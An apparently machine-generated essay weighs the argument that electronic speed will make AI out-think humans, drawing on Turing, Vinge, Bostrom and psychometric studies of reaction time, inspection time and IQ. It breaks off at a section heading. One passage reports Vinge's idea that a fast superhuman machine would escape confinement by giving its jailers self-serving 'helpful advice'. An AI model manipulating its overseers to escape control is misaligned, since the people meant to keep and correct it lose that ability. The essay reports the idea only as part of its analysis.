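# Processing speed as a measure of intelligence, and the argument that electronic circuits will out-think brains

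## The argument and the meanings of speed

Psychologists use the term "processing speed" for how quickly a person completes simple mental tasks, and many intelligence tests score it as one ability among several. Engineers use "speed" for how fast a computer's parts operate and for how much work the computer does in a given time. Nerve cells, or neurons, send at most a few hundred signals a second, while the transistors in a computer chip switch on and off billions of times a second. Some writers conclude from this gap that artificial intelligence will eventually out-think people by orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

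Written out, the argument has five premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

1. Neurons are slow: each fires at most a few hundred times a second.
2. Electronic circuits are fast: they switch billions of times a second.
3. Thinking consists of steps like these, so a circuit that carried out equivalent steps would do equivalent thinking.
4. A machine could therefore think the same thoughts as a person, far faster.
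5. Such a machine would be far more intelligent than a person.

Anyone with the right instruments can check the first two premises. The third is an assumption about what minds are. Much of the dispute comes from confusing the fourth and fifth. Premise 4 is about time. If a machine takes one second to complete a train of thought that takes a person almost three hours, it has produced nothing in that second that the person could not produce in those three hours. Premise 5 is about how good the thinking is, so it also requires either that speed is part of what "intelligence" means or that extra thinking time leads to better thinking.

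The Foresight Institute's *intelligence and the chinese room* takes the first route and includes speed in IQ, because this is what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. It then divides IQ by operations per second to measure a program's efficiency. On that definition, a program of fixed efficiency becomes twice as intelligent on a machine twice as fast, so premise 5 follows from premise 4 without further evidence. A comparison in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, counts against this definition. A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Premise 4 is about working faster, but most people who worry about superhuman machines also have better work in mind.

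### The history of the comparison

The comparison is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed testing a machine by whether it could pass for a person in a written exchange, noted that the machine parts most like nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. He thought this surplus gave a "margin of safety" to cover losses of speed elsewhere, that engineers probably had no need to make machines faster, and that the remaining problem was "mainly one of programming". Turing thus accepted premises 1 and 2 and used them to argue that speed was not the main obstacle.

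A much bolder use of speed came later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk by a mathematician and science-fiction writer at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and used speed in two arguments. First, he wrote that humans can run "what if" simulations in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between people and animals. Second, he argued that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would have about 114 years to think for every hour of theirs, and would surely find some "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. Vinge chose the figure of a million as an illustration and did not estimate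 it from neurons or chips. He also had reservations about premise 5. He called fast thinking only "weak superhumanity" and doubted that a dog's mind run at high speed would ever arrive at a human insight.

Bostrom supplied the hardware figures. In *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints, he put the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 hertz (Hz, times per second) and that of a modern microprocessor at about 2 gigahertz (GHz, billions of times per second). The sum is a single division:

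2,000,000,000 ÷ 200 = 10,000,000

That is the "seven orders of magnitude" in his text. Bostrom also compared signal speeds. Axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, conduct at 120 metres a second or less, while light travels at 300,000,000 metres a second, so optical signals are at least 2.5 million times faster. He concluded that signal speed limits how large a thinking system can be. If any two parts must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a signal has 5 milliseconds to travel each way. In that time it can travel 60 centimetres along an axon, while light covers 1,500 kilometres. Under this limit, a brain must be smaller than a large beach ball, but an electronic system could be as big as a dwarf planet.

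His conclusion from the 200 Hz figure was narrower than premise 4. A brain with parts that slow cannot do anything in under a second that takes much more than a hundred sequential steps, and it compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. Many important computer algorithms cannot be split into parts that run at the same time. He argued that a mind combining the brain's capacity for parallel work with fast sequential processing would handle many mental tasks far more efficiently. Elsewhere in the book he distinguished a mind that is merely faster from one that is better at thinking.

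The 200 Hz figure is somewhat low for a maximum firing rate. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, recorded from 92 cells of a fast-firing type in brain tissue that surgeons had removed from 24 patients, most of them with epilepsy. They injected increasingly strong half-second pulses of current until the cells could no longer produce full-sized spikes (single firings of a neuron). The highest sustainable rate averaged 338 Hz and ranged from 191 to 641 Hz across cells. These are inhibitory cells, which damp down the activity of others, and the experimenters pushed them to their limit, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a typical neuron fires in ordinary thought. Using 338 Hz instead of 200 lowers Bostrom's ratio from 10 million to about 6 million, which hardly affects the argument.

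A more serious weakness of the ratio is that it counts one tick of a chip as equal to one firing of a neuron, and a neuron may well do more in one firing than a transistor does in one switch. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would be catastrophic, allow for this. Their reasoning is in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the book's website. Suppose that hundreds of transistors represent the state of a single neuron, and that they have to change state 1,000 times in a row for every spike, because the strength of the pulse depends on 999 separate interactions along its path and no circuit can take a short cut through them. Then

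speed-up = switching rate ÷ (switches in a row per spike × firing rate)

With a billion switches a second and a hundred spikes a second, this gives

1,000,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

Applying the allowance of 1,000 to Bostrom's figures gives the same answer, because both of his rates are twice as high. A mind with that speed advantage would do about 27 years of thinking in a day.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that even the fastest neurons fire only a hundred times a second, but Wang and colleagues recorded firing at 338 Hz, which lowers the speed-up to about 3,000. The allowance of 1,000 switches in a row per spike matters more, and it is a guess. They present it as generous, not as a count of the transistor operations needed to simulate a neuron faithfully. It covers passing on a spike but not determining whether the neuron fires. They say there is no scientific consensus on how much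 computation that second step takes, though they would be surprised if the shortest possible chain of switches were much longer than a thousand. At their own rates, the machine would lose its whole advantage only if each spike took ten million switches in a row.

So the estimate has a wide margin for error as an estimate of what physics permits. It concerns hypothetical circuits built for the purpose, with as much of the work as possible built into the hardware. Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, denies that the chips running today's AI systems behave anything like this.

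Yudkowsky and Soares, too, base premise 5 on more than speed. They treat improvements in the quality of a machine's thinking as a further advantage, on top of the 10,000-fold gain in speed. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from the same website, they say that it is not, and grant that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. A companion page, *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, compares two drivers. Alice has memorised certain routes and may well be faster on them, while Beth has to stop and plan but is the better driver everywhere else.

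### Four kinds of speed

All of these calculations divide one frequency by another. A frequency measures how fast a component repeats its basic action, which is only one meaning of "fast" and is quite different from the speed of a thought.

A laundry example from a university course on computer design (Tang, 2024, *Lecture 15*) clearly separates two meanings of speed. Washing a load takes 30 minutes, drying 40 and folding 20, so one load has a *latency*, the time from the start of a task to its end, of 90 minutes. Four loads take six hours if each begins only when the last is folded. They take three and a half hours if each load goes into the washer as soon as the previous one comes out, and likewise for drying and folding. No single load goes through any faster, but *throughput*, the amount of work finished per unit of time, rises from two loads every three hours to more than three. A second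 washer and dryer would raise throughput further, but one load would still take 90 minutes.

Now suppose that one shirt has a stubborn stain, and that you cannot choose the treatment for the second wash until you have seen the shirt dry after the first. Two rounds of washing and drying take 140 minutes, and more machines would not shorten that. The limit is *serial speed*, which is how fast steps can follow one another when each needs the result of the one before. A chain of n such steps, each with a latency of t seconds, takes n × t seconds regardless of how much equipment is available, so the only ways to shorten it are to reduce t or the number of steps.

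A timing signal keeps a chip's parts in step, and the *clock rate* is the number of times it ticks each second. Unlike the other meanings of speed, clock rate counts steps that are usually too small to be useful work on their own. In the laundry, the equivalent is the ticking of the timer on the machine's control panel. At one tick a second, the timer ticks 5,400 times while one load goes from washer to folded pile. Similarly, one tick of a chip is shorter than almost any useful computation.

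The 2 GHz in Bostrom's comparison is a clock rate. The 200 Hz is the closest equivalent for a neuron, although the brain has no master clock for all its cells. His remark about a hundred steps in a second concerns serial speed. An older paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), used a firing rate of 100 Hz to estimate throughput, the amount of work the whole brain does per second, by multiplying that rate by the number of neurons and their connections. A brain can have low serial speed but high throughput because its hundred billion or so neurons work in parallel. Premise 4 needs a claim about serial speed or the latency of whole thoughts, because high throughput would let a machine think many thoughts at once but not necessarily finish any of them sooner.

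### IQ, g and correlation

An IQ score measures how well a person did on a set of mental tests compared with other people of the same age. Test makers set the average at 100 and usually scale the scores so that about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. The 15 points on either side are one standard deviation, a common measure of spread. Because an IQ is a position relative to other people, not an amount of intelligence, a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70, and no score means "10,000 times as intelligent as the average". *Superintelligence 5* says it is easy to describe what ten times the speed would do for somebody looking up a fact on the internet, but that there is no obvious way to multiply the quality of a mind by ten, or to predict search speed from IQ.

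A *correlation* is a number from −1 to +1 that describes how closely two measurements go together across a group. To compute one, a researcher converts each person's two scores to standard deviations above or below the average, multiplies them together, and averages the products over everybody. A result of +1 means that the scores, plotted against each other, fall on a straight rising line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation. With a correlation of 0.5, people who are one standard deviation above average on the first measure will typically be half a standard deviation above average on the second, with plenty of exceptions. If quicker people tend to have higher IQs, the correlation between IQ and reaction time (the time between a signal and a person's response to it) is negative, because quicker people have shorter reaction times.

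Scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. People with large vocabularies also tend to be better than average at puzzles with shapes and at mental arithmetic. *General intelligence*, or *g*, is the statistical factor that captures this tendency to do well or badly across tests. Researchers extract it from the correlations between tests, in effect by finding the weighted mix of scores that accounts for as much of the overlap as possible. An IQ score is a fair approximation to *g*, but it also reflects whatever is specific to the tests used. Some of those tests are timed, so IQ scores partly reflect speed by design.

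The psychologist Arthur Jensen (1984) found that the relation between time and accuracy on intelligence tests such as Raven's matrices, a set of pattern puzzles, depends on whether one compares questions or people. The more people got a question wrong, the longer it took on average, and this correlation was almost perfect. But across people, the correlation between time spent on the questions and the number right could be zero. Jensen called this the "test-speed paradox", and it means that any claim that clever people are quick has to specify what they are quick at.

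### Three questions for the evidence

Speed might be related to intelligence in three ways. First, it might *indicate* intelligence, so that measuring how quick people are helps to predict how well they do on tests of reasoning. A correlation is enough to show this. Second, speed might *cause* intelligence. A correlation can't establish that, because quickness might be a by-product of whatever makes a brain work well, just as a cough indicates a cold without causing it. To find out, researchers have to change a person's speed and see whether the person's reasoning changes too. Third, speed might *add to what an intelligent system can achieve*, even if it neither indicates nor causes intelligence. For example, a scientist who never had to sleep would finish more experiments than her colleagues without being more intelligent.

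Premise 5 is only a definition unless the answer to the second question is something like yes. A yes to the third would be enough to support much of Vinge's worry, since his prisoner escapes by having more time than the jailers. Studies of people can provide evidence on the first two questions, but they are limited because people differ in speed by far less than a factor of 10,000.

The objection to the whole approach is that speed is an arbitrary measure of intelligence. *Deep Blue is not that clever*, a reader's letter to The Independent about the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, argued that intelligence should measure quality of thought, since a very simple program that tried every possible move would also beat him on a fast enough machine. Mind Matters' *For Computers, Smart Is Not the Same Thing as Fast* (2021) gives an arithmetic example in which a supercomputer that tries only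 negative numbers never solves x + 2 = 5, while a pocket calculator that counts up from 0 solves it on its fourth attempt.

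## Correlational studies: do quicker people score higher on IQ tests?

Quicker people tend to score higher on IQ tests. The tendency is modest, and part of it arises because most of these tests give some credit for speed.

### How IQ tests count speed

The best-known intelligence test for adults is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, or WAIS. Its publisher, Pearson, lists two main subtests of processing speed in *Measure more with WAIS-5*, a brochure for the 2024 fifth edition. In Coding, a key pairs each digit with a symbol, and the person has two minutes to write the right symbol under as many digits as possible. In Symbol Search, the person has two minutes to look for target symbols among rows of others. Almost anybody could get every item right given enough time, so the scores depend mainly on speed.

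In the 2008 edition, both subtests were among the ten that made up the full IQ score, so a fifth of it measured processing speed directly. Pearson's *WAIS–IV vs. WAIS-5* lists seven subtests behind the new full score: Similarities, Vocabulary, Block Design, Matrix Reasoning, Figure Weights, Digit Sequencing and Coding. Only Coding measures speed directly, so the direct share of speed has fallen to one-seventh, or about 14%.

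Speed also affects scores in less obvious ways, through bonus points and time limits. In Block Design, the person copies a pattern with coloured blocks. Under the 2008 rules, a correct solution to one of the harder patterns earned four points, and a quick one up to seven. Other subtests have strict time limits, for reasons the publisher, Pearson, gives in *Test framework, revision goals, and general practice issues*. Figure Weights problems involve balancing a set of scales. People of higher ability tend to solve them more quickly, but people of low ability can eventually solve them too, so the subtest would separate the two groups less well without a limit. Matrix Reasoning, where the person picks the missing piece of a pattern, has no strict limit. Nearly everyone who answers correctly does so within 30 seconds, and extra time did not help the others.

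An examiner who thinks that slowness or poor short-term memory is hiding a person's reasoning ability can calculate a General Ability Index instead. This leaves out the subtests of processing speed and working memory (holding information in mind while using it). Five of the seven subtests remain, and two of them, Block Design and Figure Weights, are timed, so the index still depends partly on speed.

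Test makers generally base this division into abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which has three levels, with *g* at the top, broad abilities in the middle and many narrow skills at the bottom. The broad abilities include processing speed, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, acquired knowledge, working memory and visual processing. The model puts the speed of simple reactions and decisions under a separate broad ability, so a person's Coding score and reaction time measure somewhat different things.

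All the broad abilities correlate positively with *g*, so a correlation between speed and IQ doesn't make speed special. Vocabulary correlates with IQ more strongly than reaction time does, and few people would conclude that intelligence consists of knowing many words. The case for speed as the basis of intelligence has to rest on tasks so simple that they seem to measure nothing but speed.

### From Galton to Jensen's box

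Before IQ tests existed, the Victorian scientist Francis Galton expected more able people to have sharper senses and faster responses. He recorded reaction times and other measurements from more than 10,000 visitors to his laboratories. James McKeen Cattell, an American psychologist unrelated to the Cattell of the three-level model, gave similar tests to students at Columbia University.

In 1901, Cattell's student Clark Wissler compared the results with the students' grades. Grades in different subjects correlated well with one another, but the correlation between reaction time and overall class standing was only −0.02. This discouraged psychologists from using such tests for decades, although it was weak evidence. Wissler had only a few reaction times for each student, too few for a reliable average. Columbia's students were probably much more alike in ability than the general public. He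 also had no intelligence test to use, because Alfred Binet did not publish the first successful one until 1905.

Interest returned after the psychologist William Hick found in 1952 that reaction time rises in a regular way with the number of possible signals:

reaction time = a + b × log₂(n)

Here *n* is the number of equally likely signals, and log₂(n) is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to pick out one of them. That is 0 for one signal, 1 for two, 2 for four and 3 for eight. The constant *a* is the time taken to see the signal and move a finger, and the slope *b* is the extra time for each doubling of the possible signals. If *a* is 300 milliseconds (ms) and *b* is 30 ms, a person takes 300 ms with one possible signal and 390 ms with eight. Some psychologists took *b* as a measure of how fast a person processes information. *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time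 varies with age* (Der and Deary, 2017) describes the hypothesis that *b* would correlate with IQ and *a* would not.

Jensen built a device to test this. The person rests a finger on a home button, which has eight other buttons in a semicircle around it, each with a light beside it. After a warning tone and a delay, one light comes on. The person then lifts the finger and presses the button next to that light. Reaction time runs from when the light comes on until the finger leaves the home button, and movement time runs from then until the person presses the other button. The experimenter can measure both *a* and *b* by varying the number of lights in use between one, two, four and eight. The two times don't perfectly separate deciding from moving, because a person can lift the finger first and finish deciding on the way.

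Jensen's 1987 review covered 26 studies and 2,317 people. According to Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2015), in *Decomposing the relationship between mental speed and mental abilities*, he found that several measures from this kind of task together accounted for 25% of the variation in IQ. But the slope, *b*, predicted IQ less well than average reaction time did. That was a setback for the theory, since *b* was supposed to be the pure measure of mental speed, while the average includes the time taken to see a light and move a finger. It doesn't refute the theory, though, because Schubert and colleagues point out that going from two lights to four may change what a person has to do in several ways at once, in which case *b* doesn't measure any one thing purely.

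### Simpler and harder tasks

Later researchers often used simpler equipment than Jensen's. Der and Deary's device is a small box with a screen and five buttons. For *simple reaction time*, the person keeps one finger on a button and presses it whenever a zero appears. There are 8 practice trials and 20 scored ones, and the gap between a response and the next signal varies randomly from one to three seconds so that people can't anticipate it. For *choice reaction time*, the person rests two fingers of each hand on buttons marked 1 to 4 and presses the one that matches the digit on the screen, 40 times. The fingers are already on the buttons, so there is no separate movement time.

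The *odd-man-out task* uses Jensen's box but turns on three lights at once. Two of them are closer together, and the person has to press the button for the third. If lights 1, 2 and 7 come on, the answer is 7. If lights 1, 5 and 8 come on, the answer is 1, which is harder to work out. Its correlations with IQ are typically between 0.30 and 0.60 in size, larger than for most reaction-time tasks.

Schmitz, Rotter and Wilhelm (2018), in *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests*, describe it as well known that more complex speed tasks take longer and correlate more strongly with intelligence. This is a problem for the view that raw speed is what matters, because the correlation grows as the tasks require more comparing and deciding, and so become more like IQ questions.

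*Inspection time* is the best counterexample, as it involves very little thinking and no hurry to respond. Two vertical lines of different lengths appear briefly on a screen. A second figure, called a mask, then covers them so that the person cannot keep studying the image. The person says which line was longer. Anyone with normal sight gets this right if the lines stay up long enough, so the experimenter shortens the exposure until the person starts to make mistakes.

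Tsukahara, Mashburn and colleagues (2025), in *Faster, Smarter, and More Attentive*, started with an exposure of 750 ms. Each correct answer shortened the next exposure by 67 ms, and each mistake lengthened it by 201 ms. The steps became smaller as the test went on, but a mistake always changed the exposure by three times as much as a correct answer. Three correct answers therefore cancelled out one mistake, and the exposure settled around the level at which the person was right 75% of the time. The person's inspection time was the median exposure at the last four points where they switched between correct answers and mistakes.

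In the classic version, the mask extends both lines to the same length, so the shorter one grows more and can seem to move or flicker. Some people notice this and watch for the movement instead of judging the lengths. Tsukahara and colleagues prevented this strategy by placing the lines at random heights and having the mask extend each line upwards and downwards.

### How strong the correlation is

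In *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, Sheppard and Vernon (2008) reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants. The average correlation between measures of intelligence and mental speed was −0.24. Correlations ranged from −0.22 for simple reaction time to −0.40 for reaction time with eight choices. Most of the studies were small. Der and Deary examined the 93 adult samples with reaction-time results. Half of these had no more than 73 people, and the correlations ranged from −0.61 to +0.06.

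Deary, Der and Ford (2001) provide better evidence in *Reaction times and intelligence differences*. They tested 900 people aged about 56 in and around Glasgow, chosen to represent the local population, whereas most earlier researchers had used students. Scores on a test of verbal and numerical reasoning correlated −0.31 with simple reaction time and −0.49 with choice reaction time with four options.

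The standard figure for inspection time comes from *Meta-analysis of the relationship between intelligence and inspection time* (Grudnik and Kranzler, 2001), which combined studies of more than 4,100 people. It found an average correlation of −0.30, or −0.51 after correcting for statistical distortions. The corrected correlations were similar for adults (−0.51) and children (−0.44), and for visual (−0.49) and auditory (−0.58) tasks.

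There are two simple ways to put such numbers into perspective. The first is to square the correlation, which gives the share of the variation in one measurement that goes with variation in the other. Squaring −0.24 gives 0.058, so differences in speed account for about 6% of the variation in test scores. The second is to pick two people at random and ask how often the quicker one also has the higher score. If both measurements follow a bell curve, the answer is

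½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

where *r* is the size of the correlation without its minus sign and the angle is in radians. With no correlation this gives 50%, the same as tossing a coin, and for 0.24 it gives 58%.

| Measure of speed | Source | Correlation | Variation accounted for | Quicker of two people also scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Various speed tasks | Sheppard and Vernon | −0.24 | 6% | 58% |
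| Simple reaction time | Deary and colleagues | −0.31 | 10% | 60% |
| Four-choice reaction time | Deary and colleagues | −0.49 | 24% | 66% |
| Inspection time, uncorrected | Grudnik and Kranzler | −0.30 | 9% | 60% |
| Inspection time, corrected | Grudnik and Kranzler | −0.51 | 26% | 67% |

Even at the strongest correlation in the table, the quicker of two people would have the lower score a third of the time. Batteries of speed tasks correlate more strongly with IQ scores than single tasks do. Schubert and colleagues cite a later review by Jensen with correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 between sets of speed measures and sets of ability tests. But those figures were calculated by weighting the measures to make the two sets agree as closely as possible, which tends to inflate the correlation, especially in small samples.

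A larger study from the Glasgow project confirmed the 2001 results. Der and Deary tested 2,196 people in three groups, aged about 30, 50 and 69. The correlation for choice reaction time was −0.44 in the youngest group, −0.47 in the middle group and −0.53 in the oldest. For simple reaction time, the figures were −0.27, −0.30 and −0.32. The oldest group came from the same cohort as the 900 people in the earlier study, so only the two younger groups are a new test of its results.

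Der and Deary's averages also show that the differences in speed are small. The 30-year-olds took 539 ms on average to respond in the choice task, with a standard deviation of 72 ms. At a correlation of −0.44, people who scored one standard deviation above average on the reasoning test (15 points on an IQ scale) would typically respond about 32 ms, or 6%, sooner than average.

These figures are little use for predicting what a machine far faster than a person would be like. Extending the straight line through the 30-year-olds' results to a reaction time of zero gives a predicted IQ of about 149. That prediction is unreliable because it lies far outside the data, and a line based on percentage changes in speed would give a different answer. For simple reaction time, Der and Deary found that the relationship was already curved within the human range. Few people averaged much less than 200 ms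 however well they scored, and the link was strongest among low scorers.

### Why the figures vary so much

One reason is *range restriction*. A correlation shrinks when the people in a sample are too much alike, just as height would be a poor predictor of success within a professional basketball team. If the correlation in the whole population is *r*, and *k* is the spread of IQ in the sample as a fraction of the spread in the population, then the correlation in the sample will be about

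r × k ÷ √(1 − r² + r²k²)

If a university's students had IQs with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 15, *k* would be two-thirds, and a correlation of −0.49 in the population would fall to −0.35 among the students. Range restriction probably explains much of the gap between the Glasgow results and the average of all studies, though Der and Deary add that correlations between mental tests and speed tasks tend to be weaker among people of high ability anyway.

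Samples with too wide a range of ability inflate correlations. In 1976, the psychologist Ted Nettelbeck and a colleague reported a correlation of about −0.90 between inspection time and part of an IQ test. A correlation that strong would make inspection time, a task with two lines, almost as good a measure as the IQ test itself. Tsukahara and colleagues attribute such early results to small samples with an artificially wide range of ability. Mixing ages has a similar effect. When Der and Deary pooled their three age groups, the correlation for choice reaction time was −0.58, stronger than in any single group. This partly reflects age, because older people were slower and also scored lower. After they adjusted for age, the correlation weakened to −0.49.

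*Unreliability* weakens correlations too. A test is reliable to the extent that people who take it twice come out in the same order both times. Two measurements can't correlate more strongly than their reliabilities allow:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first × reliability of second)

Robison, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*, gave 255 students 24 tests twice, two weeks apart, and treated a reliability of 0.70 as the minimum acceptable. Der and Deary give a reliability of 0.67 for simple reaction time, just below that minimum, and about 0.92 for both choice reaction time and their reasoning test. With perfectly reliable measurements, the 2001 correlations would have been stronger, changing from −0.31 to about −0.39 for simple reaction time and from −0.49 to about −0.53 for choice reaction time. Unreliability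 therefore explains some, but not most, of the difference between the two tasks' correlations.

The same arithmetic explains Wissler's result. Deary and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 for simple reaction time with 20 trials a person. With five trials, the reliability would drop from 0.67 to about 0.34 and the correlation to −0.22. Restricting the sample to students with a standard deviation of 10 IQ points would reduce the correlation to −0.15. Wissler also had grades instead of IQ scores. If grades correlated with IQ at 0.4 among those students, and had no other connection with reaction time, the expected correlation would be about −0.06. The five trials, the spread of 10 points and the 0.4 are all guesses, but on any plausible values he would have found a correlation close to zero even if quickness and intelligence were related as strongly as Deary and colleagues found in Glasgow.

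Corrections like these estimate what perfect measurements of the whole population would show. Grudnik and Kranzler's corrected correlation of −0.51 for inspection time is therefore better for judging theories of intelligence, while the uncorrected −0.30 is a better guide to what a psychologist will find with real people. Corrected figures also depend on which studies are included. The corrected correlation was −0.77 for people who did not use the flicker to judge the lines and −0.60 for those who did. Both are stronger than the −0.51 for the whole sample, so the studies that asked about strategy were probably not typical.

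The Glasgow figures may also be too high because the reasoning test is timed. It has 65 questions and a ten-minute limit, which leaves about nine seconds a question. Der and Deary warn that the test therefore partly measures speed itself. Some of the −0.49 may come from people who could have answered more questions correctly with more time.

### What the correlation leaves open

Quickness and intelligence could go together because speed makes people better at reasoning. On this view, which Schmitz and colleagues call reductionist, faster basic operations improve all more complex thinking. Perhaps this is because a quicker person can finish a chain of reasoning before forgetting how it began. Other psychologists treat speed as one ability among several, with no special role in causing the rest. Or something else could make people both quick and good at reasoning.

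Tsukahara and colleagues argue for the third view and think that the something else is control of attention, the ability to focus hard and stay focused. A person whose mind wanders for a moment will miss a pair of lines that appears for a twentieth of a second, and will also lose track of a difficult puzzle. They gave 293 people aged 18 to 35 three versions of the inspection-time task, along with tests of attention, reasoning, working memory and other kinds of processing speed. In one of the attention tests, the person has to ignore a flash on one side of the screen and identify a letter that appears briefly on the other. Once the researchers took attention scores into account, inspection time was little or no further help in predicting how well people reasoned.

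Another of their tests deals more directly with mind-wandering. A circle marks a place on the screen and disappears, and the person has to watch that place for up to 12 seconds until a letter appears there for a quarter of a second. Inspection time predicted how much accuracy people lost as the wait grew longer, but the other measures of processing speed did not. This is hard to explain if inspection time measures only how fast the brain takes in an image.

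Tsukahara and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that fit this account, although both were tiny. In one, with 31 people, the correlation between inspection time and IQ fell from −0.39 to −0.17 after the researchers allowed for mistakes at the longest exposures, which people should make only when they are not paying attention. In the other, 25 people did the inspection-time task while repeating speech they heard, and the researchers told them to give priority to the speech. The people with higher intelligence then had longer inspection times. If inspection time were a fixed property of the brain, an instruction about what to concentrate on should not have reversed the usual relationship. Nettelbeck, whose early work had produced the correlation of −0.90, had given up the idea that the task measures one mechanism by the time he wrote *Correlation between inspection time and psychometric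 abilities* (2001).

The attention account has its own weakness, because many tests of attention are also tests of speed. Several of the tests that Tsukahara and colleagues used have a deadline that adapts to the person's performance, which gives quick people an advantage. Robison and colleagues describe a continuing dispute in which some psychologists argue that processing speed is the main, and perhaps the only, thing the classic attention tests have in common. If those psychologists are right, the finding that attention accounts for the link between speed and reasoning could mean little more than that one measure of speed accounts for another. More correlations of the same kind are unlikely to settle the matter.

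## Model-based studies: what in a response time goes with intelligence

An average reaction time includes the time taken to see the signal and move a finger, and it depends on how sure the person chooses to be before answering. We therefore can't tell from its correlation with IQ which part of the response is related to intelligence. Psychologists have tried to separate the parts by fitting mathematical models to people's answers and response times, and by recording electrical activity from the scalp while people respond.

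### The diffusion model

The psychologist Roger Ratcliff published the *diffusion model* in 1978, as a description of quick decisions between two answers. Suppose that a screen shows 100 dots, some black and some white, and the person has to say which colour is more common. According to the model, the response has five steps:

1. The person takes in the image.
2. A running total of evidence starts halfway between two boundaries, one for "black" and one for "white".
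3. The total moves towards the correct boundary at an average rate *v*, the *drift rate*, while random noise pushes it back and forth.
4. When the total reaches a boundary, the person settles on that answer. Noise sometimes carries the total to the wrong boundary, and the answer is then a mistake.
5. The person presses the button.

Steps 1 and 5 make up the *non-decision time*. The distance between the boundaries, *a*, is the *boundary separation*. It represents caution, because a person who wants to be surer before answering sets the boundaries further apart. Drift rate is higher for people who are good at the task and for images with a clear majority of one colour.

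If the total starts exactly halfway and the noise has a standard strength of 1, then

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−av))

mean decision time = (a ÷ 2v) × tanh(av ÷ 2)

Here exp is the exponential function, and tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in the brackets grows. The first formula gives odds of exp(av) to 1 for a correct answer, so accuracy depends only on drift rate multiplied by boundary separation.

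The second formula is distance divided by speed. The total travels a ÷ 2 in the right direction when the answer is correct, and the same distance in the wrong direction when it is a mistake. Its average progress is therefore a ÷ 2 multiplied by the difference between the share of correct answers and the share of mistakes. That difference equals tanh(av ÷ 2). Dividing the average progress by the drift rate gives the average time.

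| Case | a | v | Correct answers | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 | 1 | 82% | 0.48 s |
| Higher drift rate | 1.5 | 2 | 95% | 0.34 s |
| Less caution | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 s |
| Whole process four times as fast | 0.75 | 2 | 82% | 0.12 s |

Doubling the drift rate makes the person both faster and more accurate, as greater ability should. Narrower boundaries, which represent haste, make the person faster but less accurate. A researcher looking only at reaction times would rank the hasty person (0.23 seconds) above the able one (0.34 seconds). Non-decision time also dilutes the effect of ability. If seeing the dots and pressing the button take 0.3 seconds, doubling the drift rate shortens the whole response by less than a fifth, from 0.78 to 0.64 seconds.

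The case in which the whole process runs four times as fast corresponds to premise 4, a machine that thinks the same thoughts as a person in less time. The model measures both *a* and *v* relative to the noise, which builds up with the square root of time. Running everything four times as fast therefore doubles the drift rate *v* and halves the boundary separation *a*. Decisions take a quarter of the time and are equally accurate. To get more answers right, the person has to use some of the time saved to gather more evidence before answering. Restoring the boundary separation to 1.5 gives 95% correct in 0.34 seconds, which is still faster than before the speed-up.

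Researchers can't observe a drift rate directly, so they collect many answers from each person and find the values of *v*, *a* and non-decision time that best reproduce the share of mistakes and the distribution of response times. In the simple version of the model, accuracy determines the product of *a* and *v*, the spread of response times then gives their separate values, and non-decision time is the average response time minus the average decision time those values predict.

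### Drift rate and general intelligence

People with higher drift rates tend to have higher IQs. *Diffusion Modeling and Intelligence* (Lerche, von Krause and colleagues, 2020) describes several studies with this result. In one, Ratcliff and two colleagues estimated IQ from the vocabulary and matrix subtests of the Wechsler scale. IQ correlated 0.53 with drift rate when people judged whether strings of letters were words, and 0.55 in a test of recognition memory. But drift rate showed no link with IQ in an experiment where people made judgements of brightness and of letters.

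The other parts of the model have no consistent relationship with intelligence. Some researchers found slightly shorter non-decision times in more intelligent people, but others did not, and the results for caution (the width of the boundaries) are no clearer. This counts against the idea that intelligent people have the same decision process as everybody else, only running faster. If they did, they would tend to have narrower boundaries as well as higher drift rates, and shorter non-decision times if they also saw and moved faster. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people with faster brains could use the time they save to be more careful.

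Most earlier researchers used only a few quick, easy tasks. Lerche and colleagues gave 125 people 18 tasks involving numbers, shapes or words, some taking about 0.6 seconds and others about 3 seconds. They extracted a general factor from the drift rates, much as psychologists extract *g* from test scores, and this factor was strongly related to *g*. Drift rates for one kind of material, such as numbers, also correlated with scores on the part of the intelligence test that used the same kind of material.

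The slower tasks accounted for some differences in *g* that the quick ones did not. This was partly surprising because Jensen had reported that the correlation between response time and intelligence weakens once a task takes more than about 1.2 seconds. He suggested that people then differ more in their strategies, which makes their times harder to interpret. The diffusion model can allow for one such difference, in how people trade speed against accuracy. But three seconds is also long enough for some reasoning, which could explain part of the improvement.

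### The worst performance rule

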